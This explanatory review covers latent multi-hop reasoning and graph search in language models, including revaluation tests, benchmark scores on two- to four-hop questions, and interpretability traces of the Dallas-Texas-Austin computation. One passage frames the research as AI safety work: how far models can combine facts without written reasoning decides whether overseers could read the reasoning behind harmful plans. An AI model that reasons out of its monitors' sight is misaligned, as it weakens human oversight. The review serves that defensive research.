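# Latent multi-hop reasoning and graph pathfinding as tests of internal search in language models

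## How does a stored answer differ from a searched one?

Latent multi-hop reasoning means combining two or more facts inside a language model without writing out the intermediate steps. Graph pathfinding means finding a route through a network of points and links. Researchers use both to study how a model arrives at an answer. A model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may have learned that exact pairing in training, or it may have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, and the output is the same in both cases. In pathfinding, the model may also have worked out which of several routes leads to the goal, though a right answer can come from a lucky guess or a giveaway in the layout of the task.

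If one of the underlying facts becomes false, an answer that training stored whole stays the same, while an answer computed on the spot changes with the fact. Researchers in reinforcement learning and neuroscience drew this distinction well before anyone applied it to language models. They have defined it precisely in mathematical terms and used it in experiments on people.

### What a language model computes

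A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic operation is to give a probability to every token that could come next. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

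Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make the training text as probable as possible. To produce text, a program samples one token from the model's prediction, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. Its attention heads gather information at each position from that position and the earlier ones, with learned weights that set how much each position contributes. Its feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common reading of this block as a key-value memory: some of its weights detect patterns, and others hold what a detected pattern adds to the vector. Both parts add their output to what is already there,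 so that, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it in symbols, the vector h after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run from the input tokens through all the layers to those probabilities.

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take when each step needs the result of the one before. A result computed at layer 20 is available to layer 21 and above, but not to layer 10, which has already run. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, identifies depth as the main bottleneck for reasoning without written steps. It cites theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal, which implies, under standard complexity-theory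 assumptions, that a fixed-depth transformer cannot decide in one pass whether two nodes are connected in graphs of unlimited size.

A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning. In a chain of thought, it writes intermediate steps as tokens before the answer, and each token is fed back into the first layer, so all the layers can use it. In latent reasoning, the intermediate results are not fed back this way and exist only as activations, the numbers inside the model's vectors. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that a single token carries about 15 bits, while a vector of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers can hold about 40,960, though a model may use far less of that capacity. Latent reasoning can therefore carry more information per step than written reasoning, but it is limited to a small, fixed number of steps, whereas written reasoning can continue for as long as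 there is room to write.

A set of facts can be represented as a graph in which each entity is a node and each fact is an edge, a labelled link from one node to another. For example, "Dallas, is in the state of, Texas" is one edge and "Texas, has the capital, Austin" is another. A single stored fact is called an atomic fact, and a step along an edge is called a hop. Answering the question about Dallas takes two hops through Texas, the bridge entity, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Edges are in-context if the prompt lists them, so that attention can pick them out of the text, and in-weights if the model learned them in training and must retrieve them from its parameters.

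### Stored values, stored maps and one-step models

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can use rewards to learn which actions to take. The agent moves among states, some of which carry a reward, and the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1.

*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) classifies the methods by what they store. Model-free methods store the value of each state. They learn these values from experience, adjusting each one towards the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next state, and look them up when making a choice. Model-based methods store a one-step model of the world, which records which state follows which and where the rewards are. To choose, they use this model to simulate one state after another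 and add up the rewards, a process called a roll-out. Roll-outs can answer almost any question about the future, but the number needed for a good estimate can grow exponentially with the length of the path, which is the reason for storing answers instead.

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a compromise. It stores where the agent is likely to go and leaves the rewards out. Let P be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the agent's current policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, and let R be the list of rewards. P gives the chances one step ahead, P² two steps ahead, and so on, so a discounted sum of these powers counts how much the agent will visit each state from each starting point. In the form that Fang, Aronov and colleagues (2023), in *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation*,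 use, with P for their T, the sum is

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

and the values follow from a single multiplication, V = M R.

Take a chain of three states, A to B to C, where the journey ends at C. Let γ be 0.9, and let C carry a reward of 10 and the other two nothing. The matrix M is then:

| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
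| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The value of A is its row of the table times the rewards: 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. In the same way V(B) is 9 and V(C) is 10. (Carvalho and colleagues begin the count at the next state instead of the present one, which would make V(A) equal to 9. Nothing else in the argument depends on this.)

Suppose the reward at C falls from 10 to 2. The agent changes one entry in R, multiplies again and gets V(A) = 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, which is correct. It does not need to return to A or simulate anything.

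Rerouting an edge has a different effect. Suppose the reward at C is 10 again, but B now leads to a new state D with no reward, and the agent learns this by starting from B. It can correct the row for B, but the row for A still has 0.81 in the column for C. The stored map therefore still gives V(A) = 8.1, when the true value is now zero. The agent can't remove the link from B to C, because M has already summed over all the links and has no separate entry for that one. The usual learning rule corrects the row for A only when the agent sets out from A again.

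| What the agent keeps | V(A) after the reward at C falls to 2 | V(A) after B is rerouted to D |
|---|---|---|
| Values (model-free) | 8.1, wrong | 8.1, wrong |
| Successor representation | 1.62, right | 8.1, wrong |
| One-step model (model-based) | 1.62, right | 0, right |

Finding M inside a system would not show whether the system had stored it or computed it. Fang and colleagues describe a recurrent network, whose neurons feed back into each other, with connections that store only the one-step transitions. Each cycle of activity extends the prediction by one transition, and when the activity settles, it equals a row of M. They compare this network with a feedforward network that stores M in its weights. The two can give identical outputs as long as the maze doesn't change. If it does change, correcting the single link out of B also corrects the recurrent network's prediction at A, while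 the feedforward network has more to relearn.

### Revaluation tests in people

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested this difference experimentally in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. In their first study, 58 people learned pairs of three-image sequences in which one sequence ended in a larger reward than the other. The participants then saw the sequences again from the middle image onwards, with one of two changes. In reward revaluation, the rewards at the two ends were swapped. In transition revaluation, the rewards stayed the same, but each middle image now led to the other sequence's end image. Either change made the worse starting image the better one, and by the same amount. The participants then said which starting image they preferred, without having seen either since the change.

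An agent with stored values should ignore changes to both rewards and links, and a model-based agent should adjust equally to both. An agent that relies only on the successor representation should adjust to new rewards but miss new links. People adjusted more to new rewards than to new links, as the successor representation predicts, but they did adjust to both. The difference between these two conditions was modest (paired t = 2.89) compared with the difference between each of them and a control condition with no change (t = 10.14 for rewards, 9.05 for links). Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine the successor representation with model-based computation. Participants also took longest to answer after links changed, which is consistent with some of them recomputing the answer.

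A second experiment, a game of moving through the rooms of a castle, gave evidence against the alternative explanation that people find links harder to learn than rewards. In one condition, a large new reward appeared in a room that participants previously had reason to avoid, which changed the best move in a middle room. Participants only had to learn about a reward, yet they changed their first move about as rarely as when the links had changed. The successor representation predicts this too, because M records where the agent's old choices led.

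That dependence on old choices matters wherever a path forks. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, had 100 people choose between two islands and then between two boats at the chosen island. A model-based agent values an island by its better boat. An agent with a successor representation averages the values of the boats, weighted by how often it has picked each one, so its estimate still reflects old choices after the rewards change. The participants mixed the two strategies and relied less on the successor representation when it was less reliable. Kahn and Daw estimated its weight at 0.60 after reward changes that left the better boat at each island the same, and at 0.34 after changes that reversed which boat was better.

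It is unclear how far this extends beyond tasks designed to detect it. *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning* found that, in a maze participants explored within arm's reach, mixtures of model-based and model-free learning fitted behaviour better than models with a successor representation.

A correct response to a changed link also does not show when the answer was computed. The brain might update its stored map before the question comes, possibly through hippocampal replay, in which cells that represent places fire in sequence while an animal rests, as if tracing a route. *The hippocampus as a generative model* describes rats whose replay predicted the path they took next, but also studies in which replay had little to do with the next choice. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* leans towards the view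 that replay maintains memory rather than supports planning.

### Recall, composition and search

Revaluation distinguishes a stored answer from one that the system computes when asked. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a language model by editing a fact in it. However, the test doesn't show whether the system searched among options or just looked up one step after another. An agent that gets the rerouted chain right has looked up what follows A and then what follows B, with no options to choose between at either step.

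A model recalls an answer if it looks up something stored during training, either the answer itself or a summary like M that yields it in one step. It composes an answer if it chains separately stored facts without choosing among alternatives. It searches if it works out which of several alternatives leads to the goal. For the question about Dallas, recall would be a direct association from "Dallas", "state" and "capital" to "Austin", while composition would link Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin. There are no branches to search, because Dallas is in one state and that state has one capital. A two-hop question of this kind can therefore be good evidence of composition, but it cannot be evidence of search.

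A test of search needs a graph with a fork. In the path-star task, for example, a start node might have five separate arms, each four edges long, with the goal at the end of one. The five first moves look alike from the start node, so to pick the right one, a model has to connect the start to the goal through nodes further out. It doesn't have to try the arms in turn. Because the arms never meet, it could trace the correct arm back from the goal to the start without reaching a fork, using a chain of lookups. This would still count as search, because the result determines which first move to choose. Blind guessing is right one time in five, so a model's score should be compared with that baseline.

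A right answer is evidence of composition or search only if the test has ruled out simpler ways to get it, such as recalling a memorised answer. Pan and colleagues report work on edited facts that found "shortcut neurons", which link the first entity of a question directly to the last, bypassing the bridge entity. A tester can guard against this by using invented facts and freshly generated graphs, or by choosing first and last entities that never occur together in the training text, though this is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet.

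A model can also be right by guessing a common answer. If it always answers "the United States" when asked for the birth country of a novel's author, it will be right fairly often without knowing the author or even the novel. Pan and colleagues cite a study in which pretrained models, given a prompt with distracting facts, fell back on answers that looked plausible on the surface. It helps to balance the answers in the test and to ask each question again with the first entity removed. If the model still answers correctly, it did not get the answer by following the facts.

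The hardest shortcut to spot is a local cue, a feature of the prompt or training data that gives away the answer without the intended work. Pan and colleagues describe a study of arithmetic in which models treated operations as if their order made no difference. This approach worked well enough on problems with a fixed template, but performance collapsed once the experimenters shuffled the premises. Graph tasks can contain similar cues. For example, the edge that leads towards the goal might always come first in the list, or the correct arm might be longer than the rest. Random node names, shuffled edges and arms of equal length remove these cues, but not the one that ordinary next-token training supplies. When a model is learning to predict a path, it sees the correct nodes so far, so once it has seen the first node of the correct arm, it can find each later node by looking up one edge.

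## How often do language models combine facts without writing out the steps?

Language models often get a two-hop question wrong when they have to answer immediately, even if they know both facts behind it. A model that can write out its reasoning has little trouble naming the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", because it can first write that the performer is John Lennon and then that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models frequently fail on such questions when they have to give the name right away. Press and colleagues (2023) called this shortfall the compositionality gap. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that the term refers to two-hop questions a model gets wrong even though it answers both of the single-hop questions correctly.

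Researchers are interested in the gap partly because of AI safety. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* argues that if models struggle to combine even two facts silently, they may also have to write out the much longer reasoning needed to cause serious harm, and people could then read it. But the early evidence was mixed. Yang and colleagues (2024) also saw models fail on two-hop questions whose parts they could answer, yet for prompts like "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" they found signs inside the models that the models had identified the singer. And when a model did answer a two-hop question correctly, it was hard to tell whether it had combined two facts or used a shortcut.

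### Questions that rule out shortcuts

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* tried to settle this with a dataset called SOCRATES (short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning"). The dataset leaves out every question whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training text. The question about Dallas would not qualify, because many web pages mention both Dallas and Austin. The dataset also leaves out questions that a model might get right by guessing a common answer or by matching only part of the wording. For example, a model can guess the capital of a novelist's home country from the novelist's Japanese-sounding name, without knowing anything else about the novelist.

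The filters probably skew the remaining questions towards less familiar combinations of entities, because entities that appear together in text tend to be well known. A model may therefore do worse on these questions than on everyday ones.

The builders measured latent composability, which is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly without writing any steps, counting only the questions for which it gets both single facts right. A model that knows both facts for 400 questions and answers 100 of those questions correctly has a latent composability of 25%, however many other facts it lacks. The compositionality gap is 100% minus the latent composability.

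The best models of the time, the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5% when it was a year. With differences this large, an average over all the questions is not very informative, because it depends mostly on the mix of bridge entities. A model with both of these scores would average 42.5% on a dataset split evenly between countries and years, and 72.5% on one with nine country questions for every year question. The models did much better with a chain of thought, so they could use the facts once they had written the first one down.

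It is less clear why countries work so well as bridge entities. Part of the reason may be that many sentences start from a country and go on to its capital, currency or leader, while few start from the year of somebody's birth and go on to what else happened that year. Years are also easy to confuse with the years next to them, and a model that is off by one will look up the wrong second fact. Both explanations are conjectures, but both place the failure in the second hop. That would fit the studies of model internals that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reviews, in which models often retrieve the bridge entity correctly but then don't use it in their higher layers.

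### Chains of two, three and four facts

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, later tested newer models on questions whose bridges are mostly numbers. Every question starts from a fact whose value is a whole number, such as the atomic number of an element, the age at which a famous person died, or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. That number then leads to something else, such as the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the union in that position, or the person who won a certain prize in the year 1900 plus the number. A two-hop example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question might go from the atomic number of lanthanum, which is 57, to the winner of the 1957 Nobel Prize in Literature, and then to the day of the month on which that winner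 was born.

Greenblatt took several precautions against shortcuts. Each type of question has many possible answers, so a model that always gives the most common one scores below 5%. The facts in a chain are mostly unrelated, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the whole combination. Greenblatt also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which appear so often beside a name (in this case Andrew Johnson) that a model can treat them as another way of writing the name. A two-hop question containing such a phrase would then require only one hop.

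Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. When it couldn't, nearly all its errors were therefore failures to combine facts it knew. Some errors by older models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, may instead come from facts they didn't know. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly.

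Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest. Claude Opus 4 scored much lower, though still higher than the newer Opus 4.5. The table gives their scores with and without filler tokens, which are tokens with no useful content placed after the question.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
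| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, a steeper fall than the shorter chains would suggest. If each link after the first fact succeeded 60% of the time, independently of the others, Gemini 3 Pro would get 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the three-hop questions right, close to the actual 34%, and about 22% of the four-hop questions. This calculation is rough, because the longer questions aren't just the shorter ones with a hop added, and many of the four-hop questions pass through obscure facts such as an actor's birthday. Still, we would expect such a drop if a model runs out of layers before it reaches the last lookup.

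Another comparison suggests that the number of consecutive steps matters. Greenblatt asked models to add two numbers they had to recall, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. A model can retrieve both numbers at the same time and then add them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% on these questions and Opus 4.5 scored 85.7%. When asked instead for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which takes one more lookup after the addition, Gemini 3 Pro fell to 36.0% and Opus 4.5 to 7.3%. When adding six recalled numbers, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the correct total about three-quarters of the time, although the typical total was close to 300.

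Accuracy also depends on how familiar the facts are. On a subset that Greenblatt judged to use better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, possibly because of quirks in how it responds to different prompts. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini remembers prize winners unusually well, and the subset left them out.

We also can't be sure that Gemini 3 Pro answered without written reasoning, because Google doesn't let users turn reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply, allowed at most 20 tokens, and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. The service might still have generated some reasoning without returning it, and Greenblatt put the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%. The near-chance results on four-hop questions are evidence against hidden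 reasoning, since even a short written chain would have helped there.

### Why meaningless tokens can help

Greenblatt's filler was the numbers from 1 to 300. The filler is part of the prompt, so the model doesn't pass intermediate results back through the first layer as it would by writing a chain of thought. Each added token gets its own vector at every layer, which adds some computation. In an ordinary transformer, this lets the model do more work in parallel, perhaps retrieving a fact it missed at an earlier position, but it doesn't allow more consecutive steps because the number of layers stays the same. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as filler.

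In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler, whereas Opus 4.5 rose from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics problems. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a finding that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with training designed for the purpose. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, Gemini and Claude had no such training. The same paper also tries to decode what models compute at the filler positions. It found that the benefit grows with the length of the filler, levels off, and finally declines.

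Filler can also lower accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on a large open model, Qwen3.5-397B, and found that lists of words such as animals or fruits cut its multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to nearly zero. In contrast, adding filler nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions. Scores without written reasoning therefore depend on the exact prompt.

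### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Rohan Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 multi-hop prompts, many of them new so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. Each model answered every prompt at least 20 times, under instructions to answer immediately. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any response. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

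Four of the prompts are versions of one question, each starting one step earlier. The shortest asks for the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after, then the number of letters in the surname, and then the element with that atomic number. Instead of naming Belgrade, the second version describes it as the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube. The third describes the Danube as the longest river flowing through Ulm, and the last describes Ulm as the city where Albert Einstein was born.

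| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% |

Few airports bear an inventor's name, so a model could pick the right one without working out the city. But if Astra always did this, its score would not fall as the chain gets longer. The lowest scores are hard to interpret because some correct answers could be guesses. Most surnames have four to ten letters, so there are about seven likely elements, and a guess among them would be right about one time in seven. Astra's 20% on the last version is four correct answers out of 20, which is hardly distinguishable from guessing. The difference between 70% and 62% is also small, at four answers out of 50.

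Subramani put Astra's limit at four or five hops when at least one of them needs a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two or three, but called the study unsystematic. It doesn't establish how often Astra would succeed on a broad set of questions like Greenblatt's. Still, Astra did much better than Sol on prompts where guessing is not a plausible explanation. In one, the models had to name the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make the national drink of the country with a red disc on a white flag. Astra was right every time, and Sol was right once in 20 attempts.

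One possible reason is a change in architecture. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its vectors through the same layers more than once. In one open model that Sebastian Raschka describes, 22 layers are applied twice, for an effective depth of 44. If a model can retrieve a fact only in its early layers, looping gives it another chance to do so after it has found the bridge entity. OpenAI has not confirmed the report, and its chief scientist has said that the depth of computation in its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That range allows for more depth than GPT-4 had, but Raschka notes that adding ordinary layers could achieve the same depth. He thinks better training and data are the main reasons for Astra's overall performance.

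*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* estimates how long a person would take to do the tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning. One of these tasks, N-hop lookup, has chains of up to ten hops. Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. The task's name suggests that the prompt supplies the links to follow. If so, the task tests whether a model can chain lookups, but not whether it can find each fact in its weights, which is the harder part of Subramani's questions.

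### When the prompt contains the facts

Greenblatt also tested Opus 4.5 with the facts supplied in a table for each hop, which listed every possible entry, such as the physicist who won the Nobel Prize in each year. With the question and tables repeated, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. When answering from memory, it had scored lower on two-hop questions than Opus 4, which got 31%. Matching text in a table is apparently much easier for it than retrieving one fact from its weights and using that fact to retrieve another.

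Smaller models can fail even when the facts are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one to two trillion tokens of text. Some were transformers, and the others were linear models, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size. All were base models, trained only to predict text, with no further training to follow instructions or reason.

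The test is about as simple as a two-hop question can be. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then matches each of three other people to one of them in sentences like "Bob was born in the same year as Ann." It ends with an unfinished sentence about someone in the second group, just before the birth year. The model has to find the person in the first group with the same birth year and copy that year. The names are random and the birth years are three different years between 1950 and 2009, so memorized facts can't help. The prompt is about 100 tokens long, not counting a short instruction.

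Choosing one of the three years at random would be correct 33.3% of the time. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did clearly better, at about 50%. Every other type of model stayed within five percentage points of chance, even though Allen-Zhu reported the best result from two or three training runs for each. When the sentences were spread through 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text, the largest transformers lost most of their advantage.

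A model that scores 50% is far from reliable at this skill, and it could reach that score in different ways. It could solve a quarter of the questions and guess on the rest, which gives 25% + 75% ÷ 3 = 50%. It could also never find the right person but always rule out one of the three years and guess between the other two.

The models failed even though they could read the sentences. In a one-hop version, which states five people's birth years and asks for the first person's, every type of model scored at least 99.1% without background text. The prompt ends the same way as the two-hop version, so the format was familiar too. Two-hop accuracy remained near chance when Allen-Zhu used cities and colleges instead of birth years, and when he tried other wordings and answer formats.

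The transformer architecture itself is not the obstacle either. Allen-Zhu had earlier trained a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters to near-perfect accuracy on an artificial multi-hop task. This small model had extra connections between neighbouring tokens, but so did some of the large ones. The main difference was that the small model's training data contained many examples of multi-hop reasoning. At the scale of these experiments, models seem to learn two-hop lookup slowly, if at all, from ordinary web text.

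### Comparing models and datasets

The results don't show whether post-training, the instruction and reasoning training that follows pretraining, accounts for the difference between Allen-Zhu's models and Opus 4.5. Commercial models probably also differ from the 8-billion-parameter transformers in size and in the amount and kind of text they learned from, and Greenblatt's prompts repeated the question and the tables. Any of these could contribute to the difference. A fair test would be to give one model the same questions before and after post-training.

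Allen-Zhu expects post-training to do little for a skill that the base model lacks. In earlier controlled experiments, models that had not learned to correct their own mistakes during pretraining could not learn it in a short later stage, and needed about as much training as pretraining had taken. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends mixing simple reasoning examples into the pretraining text from early on. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence comes from experiments on other skills, because nobody post-trained the 64 models and repeated the birth-year test. A high score from a commercial model such as Gemini or Astra doesn't contradict the argument or show that ordinary web text is enough, because the model's developer may have followed the same advice.

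The datasets differ as much as the models. SOCRATES leaves out questions when the model doesn't know the underlying facts, while Greenblatt's scores count every question. This matters little for Opus 4.5, which knew almost all the facts, but it could matter a lot for GPT-4. Greenblatt's bridges are mostly numbers, so Gemini 3 Pro's 60% is better compared with the 5% on SOCRATES's year questions than with the 80% on its country questions, though even that comparison is loose. Using invented facts prevents models from relying on memorised answers, but models learn these facts through fine-tuning, and they combine fine-tuned facts much less often than facts from pretraining.

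Comparisons within a single dataset avoid most of these problems. On Greenblatt's two-hop questions, the best score rose from 9.7% with GPT-4 to 60% with Gemini 3 Pro. Better knowledge of the individual facts may account for part of that rise. The guessing rate is below 5%, which is too low to explain it.

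## What happens inside a model as it answers a two-hop question?

A common explanation is that, given the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model's early layers identify John Lennon as the performer and its later layers look up his spouse. A model could then store both facts and still fail because it identifies Lennon too late, leaving too few layers for the second lookup. If this explanation is right, researchers should find Lennon represented in the model's vectors before Yoko Ono, and replacing his representation with another performer's partway through the layers should change the answer.

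### Reading and replacing activations

The logit lens is the simplest way to read a vector from the middle of a model. It applies the model's final step, which turns the last layer's vector into token probabilities, to a vector from an earlier layer. If "Lennon" is the most probable token at layer 15, the vector there already contains information that favours "Lennon" as an output, though later layers may not use it. The vector may contain information about Lennon even when the lens doesn't show his name, because early layers often encode information differently from the last layer, in a form the lens can't read.

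Patchscopes gets the model itself to describe the vector. The experimenter runs the model on a second prompt, which gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and then ends with "x". The vector for "x" is replaced with one copied from the original run, and the model continues the pattern. If it writes about John Lennon, the copied vector held enough information for the model to name him. This often works in early layers where the logit lens fails. However, the layers that process the second prompt might derive "Lennon" from a vector that held only the information needed to identify him. Patchscopes would then suggest that the original run identified him earlier than it did.

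Activation patching tests whether an activation matters to the output. The experimenter replaces it with one from a different run, lets the model finish, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depends on something in that activation, but not necessarily on the entity the experimenter had in mind, because the vector encodes many things. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have another way to reach the same answer.

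### From "Imagine" to Yoko Ono

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used these tools on six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, they removed the prompts it could answer from an incomplete question, such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared prompts that the model answered correctly with prompts it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

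Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity from the vector at "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. When the model answered correctly, the answer appeared at the last token of the prompt in 71% to 86% of cases, usually in later layers. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the answer at layer 16.9.

Information about Lennon also has to get from "Imagine" to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. To find out when this happens, Biran and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to "Imagine" for seven layers at a time. They also looked for the bridge entity at the last token. At least one of their methods detected a transfer in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

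If models fail because the bridge entity appears too late, it should appear later when the answer is wrong than when it is right. It did in four of the six models. The largest relative delay was in Llama 3 8B, where the average layer at which it appeared rose from 8.9 to 11.9. In the other two models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong, so lateness can't be the whole explanation.

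Back-patching tests the idea more directly. The experimenter records a vector at one layer, runs the same prompt again, and inserts the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. If the model resolves the first hop to Lennon at layer 20, inserting that result at layer 8 could leave enough layers to complete the second hop. A looped transformer similarly passes its results through the same layers again. Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position of the patch. Since the vector came from the model's own run on the same prompt, the patch added no outside information.

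In those percentages, a failure counts as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, and the pairs were independent, 39% of failures would look repairable. Neighbouring pairs have similar effects, so luck should account for less than that. At the last token, back-patching also worked best when it moved vectors from high layers to low ones, as the sequential account predicts, because this gives the model more layers for the second lookup. The 66% is an upper limit that depends on already knowing the answer and picking the best pair, and Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical way to improve accuracy.

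### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced one two-hop answer in much more detail. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin" with 98% probability.

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for the feed-forward blocks. The replacement has 30 million features, which are units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. An attribution graph shows which features were active on a particular prompt and how much each contributed to later features and the output. The researchers removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

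In the graph, features for Dallas, with some help from features for the word "state", activate features for Texas. In parallel, features for "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city. The Texas and capital-naming features then jointly raise the probability of "Austin", partly by acting on the output directly and partly through features that favour that word.

An attribution graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement model. It also takes the original's attention patterns as given, without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes. They therefore tested the Dallas graph by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features also became less active,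 and the model's top answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), which are the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the capital-naming features instead, the model's completions were no longer capitals.

The most informative test replaced the bridge entity. The researchers recorded the features for California on a matching prompt about Oakland. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". They repeated the test with other places:

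| Features activated in place of Texas | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| California | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt mentioned Dallas every time, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain these answers. The later part of the computation finds the capital of whatever place it receives. It does so less readily for places that aren't US states, since the last three swaps needed features four times as strong as the first two.

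The graph also contains a direct connection from the Dallas features to the features for "Austin", bypassing Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning and a shortcut coexist in the model. Each layer adds its output to the same vector, so for this prompt, recalling the answer directly and composing it through Texas can both raise the probability of "Austin".

How much each route contributes is less clear. Suppressing the Texas features cut the probability of "Austin" from 98% to about 6%, but the direct route may be stronger than this drop suggests. The researchers set the features to a negative multiple of their normal value, not to zero. Negative Texas features could push the model away from "Austin" and cancel out a direct route that would otherwise have been sufficient.

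Other researchers have found the two-step route in smaller open models. Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced it through individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50 questions about state capitals. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the labelling of such graphs, describes the mechanism in Llama as very similar to the one in Claude. In *MicroLens* (2026), a study of the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B, the state became readable before the capital in 92% of the 25 US questions that the model got right. In most of its errors, the model gave the state instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa. We would expect this if the first lookup succeeded and the second didn't happen in time.

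### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenge the sequential account with longer questions in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on two-, three- and four-hop questions for which the model produced each fact and the final answer correctly. They looked for the first bridge entity at the last token of the question's subject ("Imagine" in the earlier example) and for the final answer at the last token of the question.

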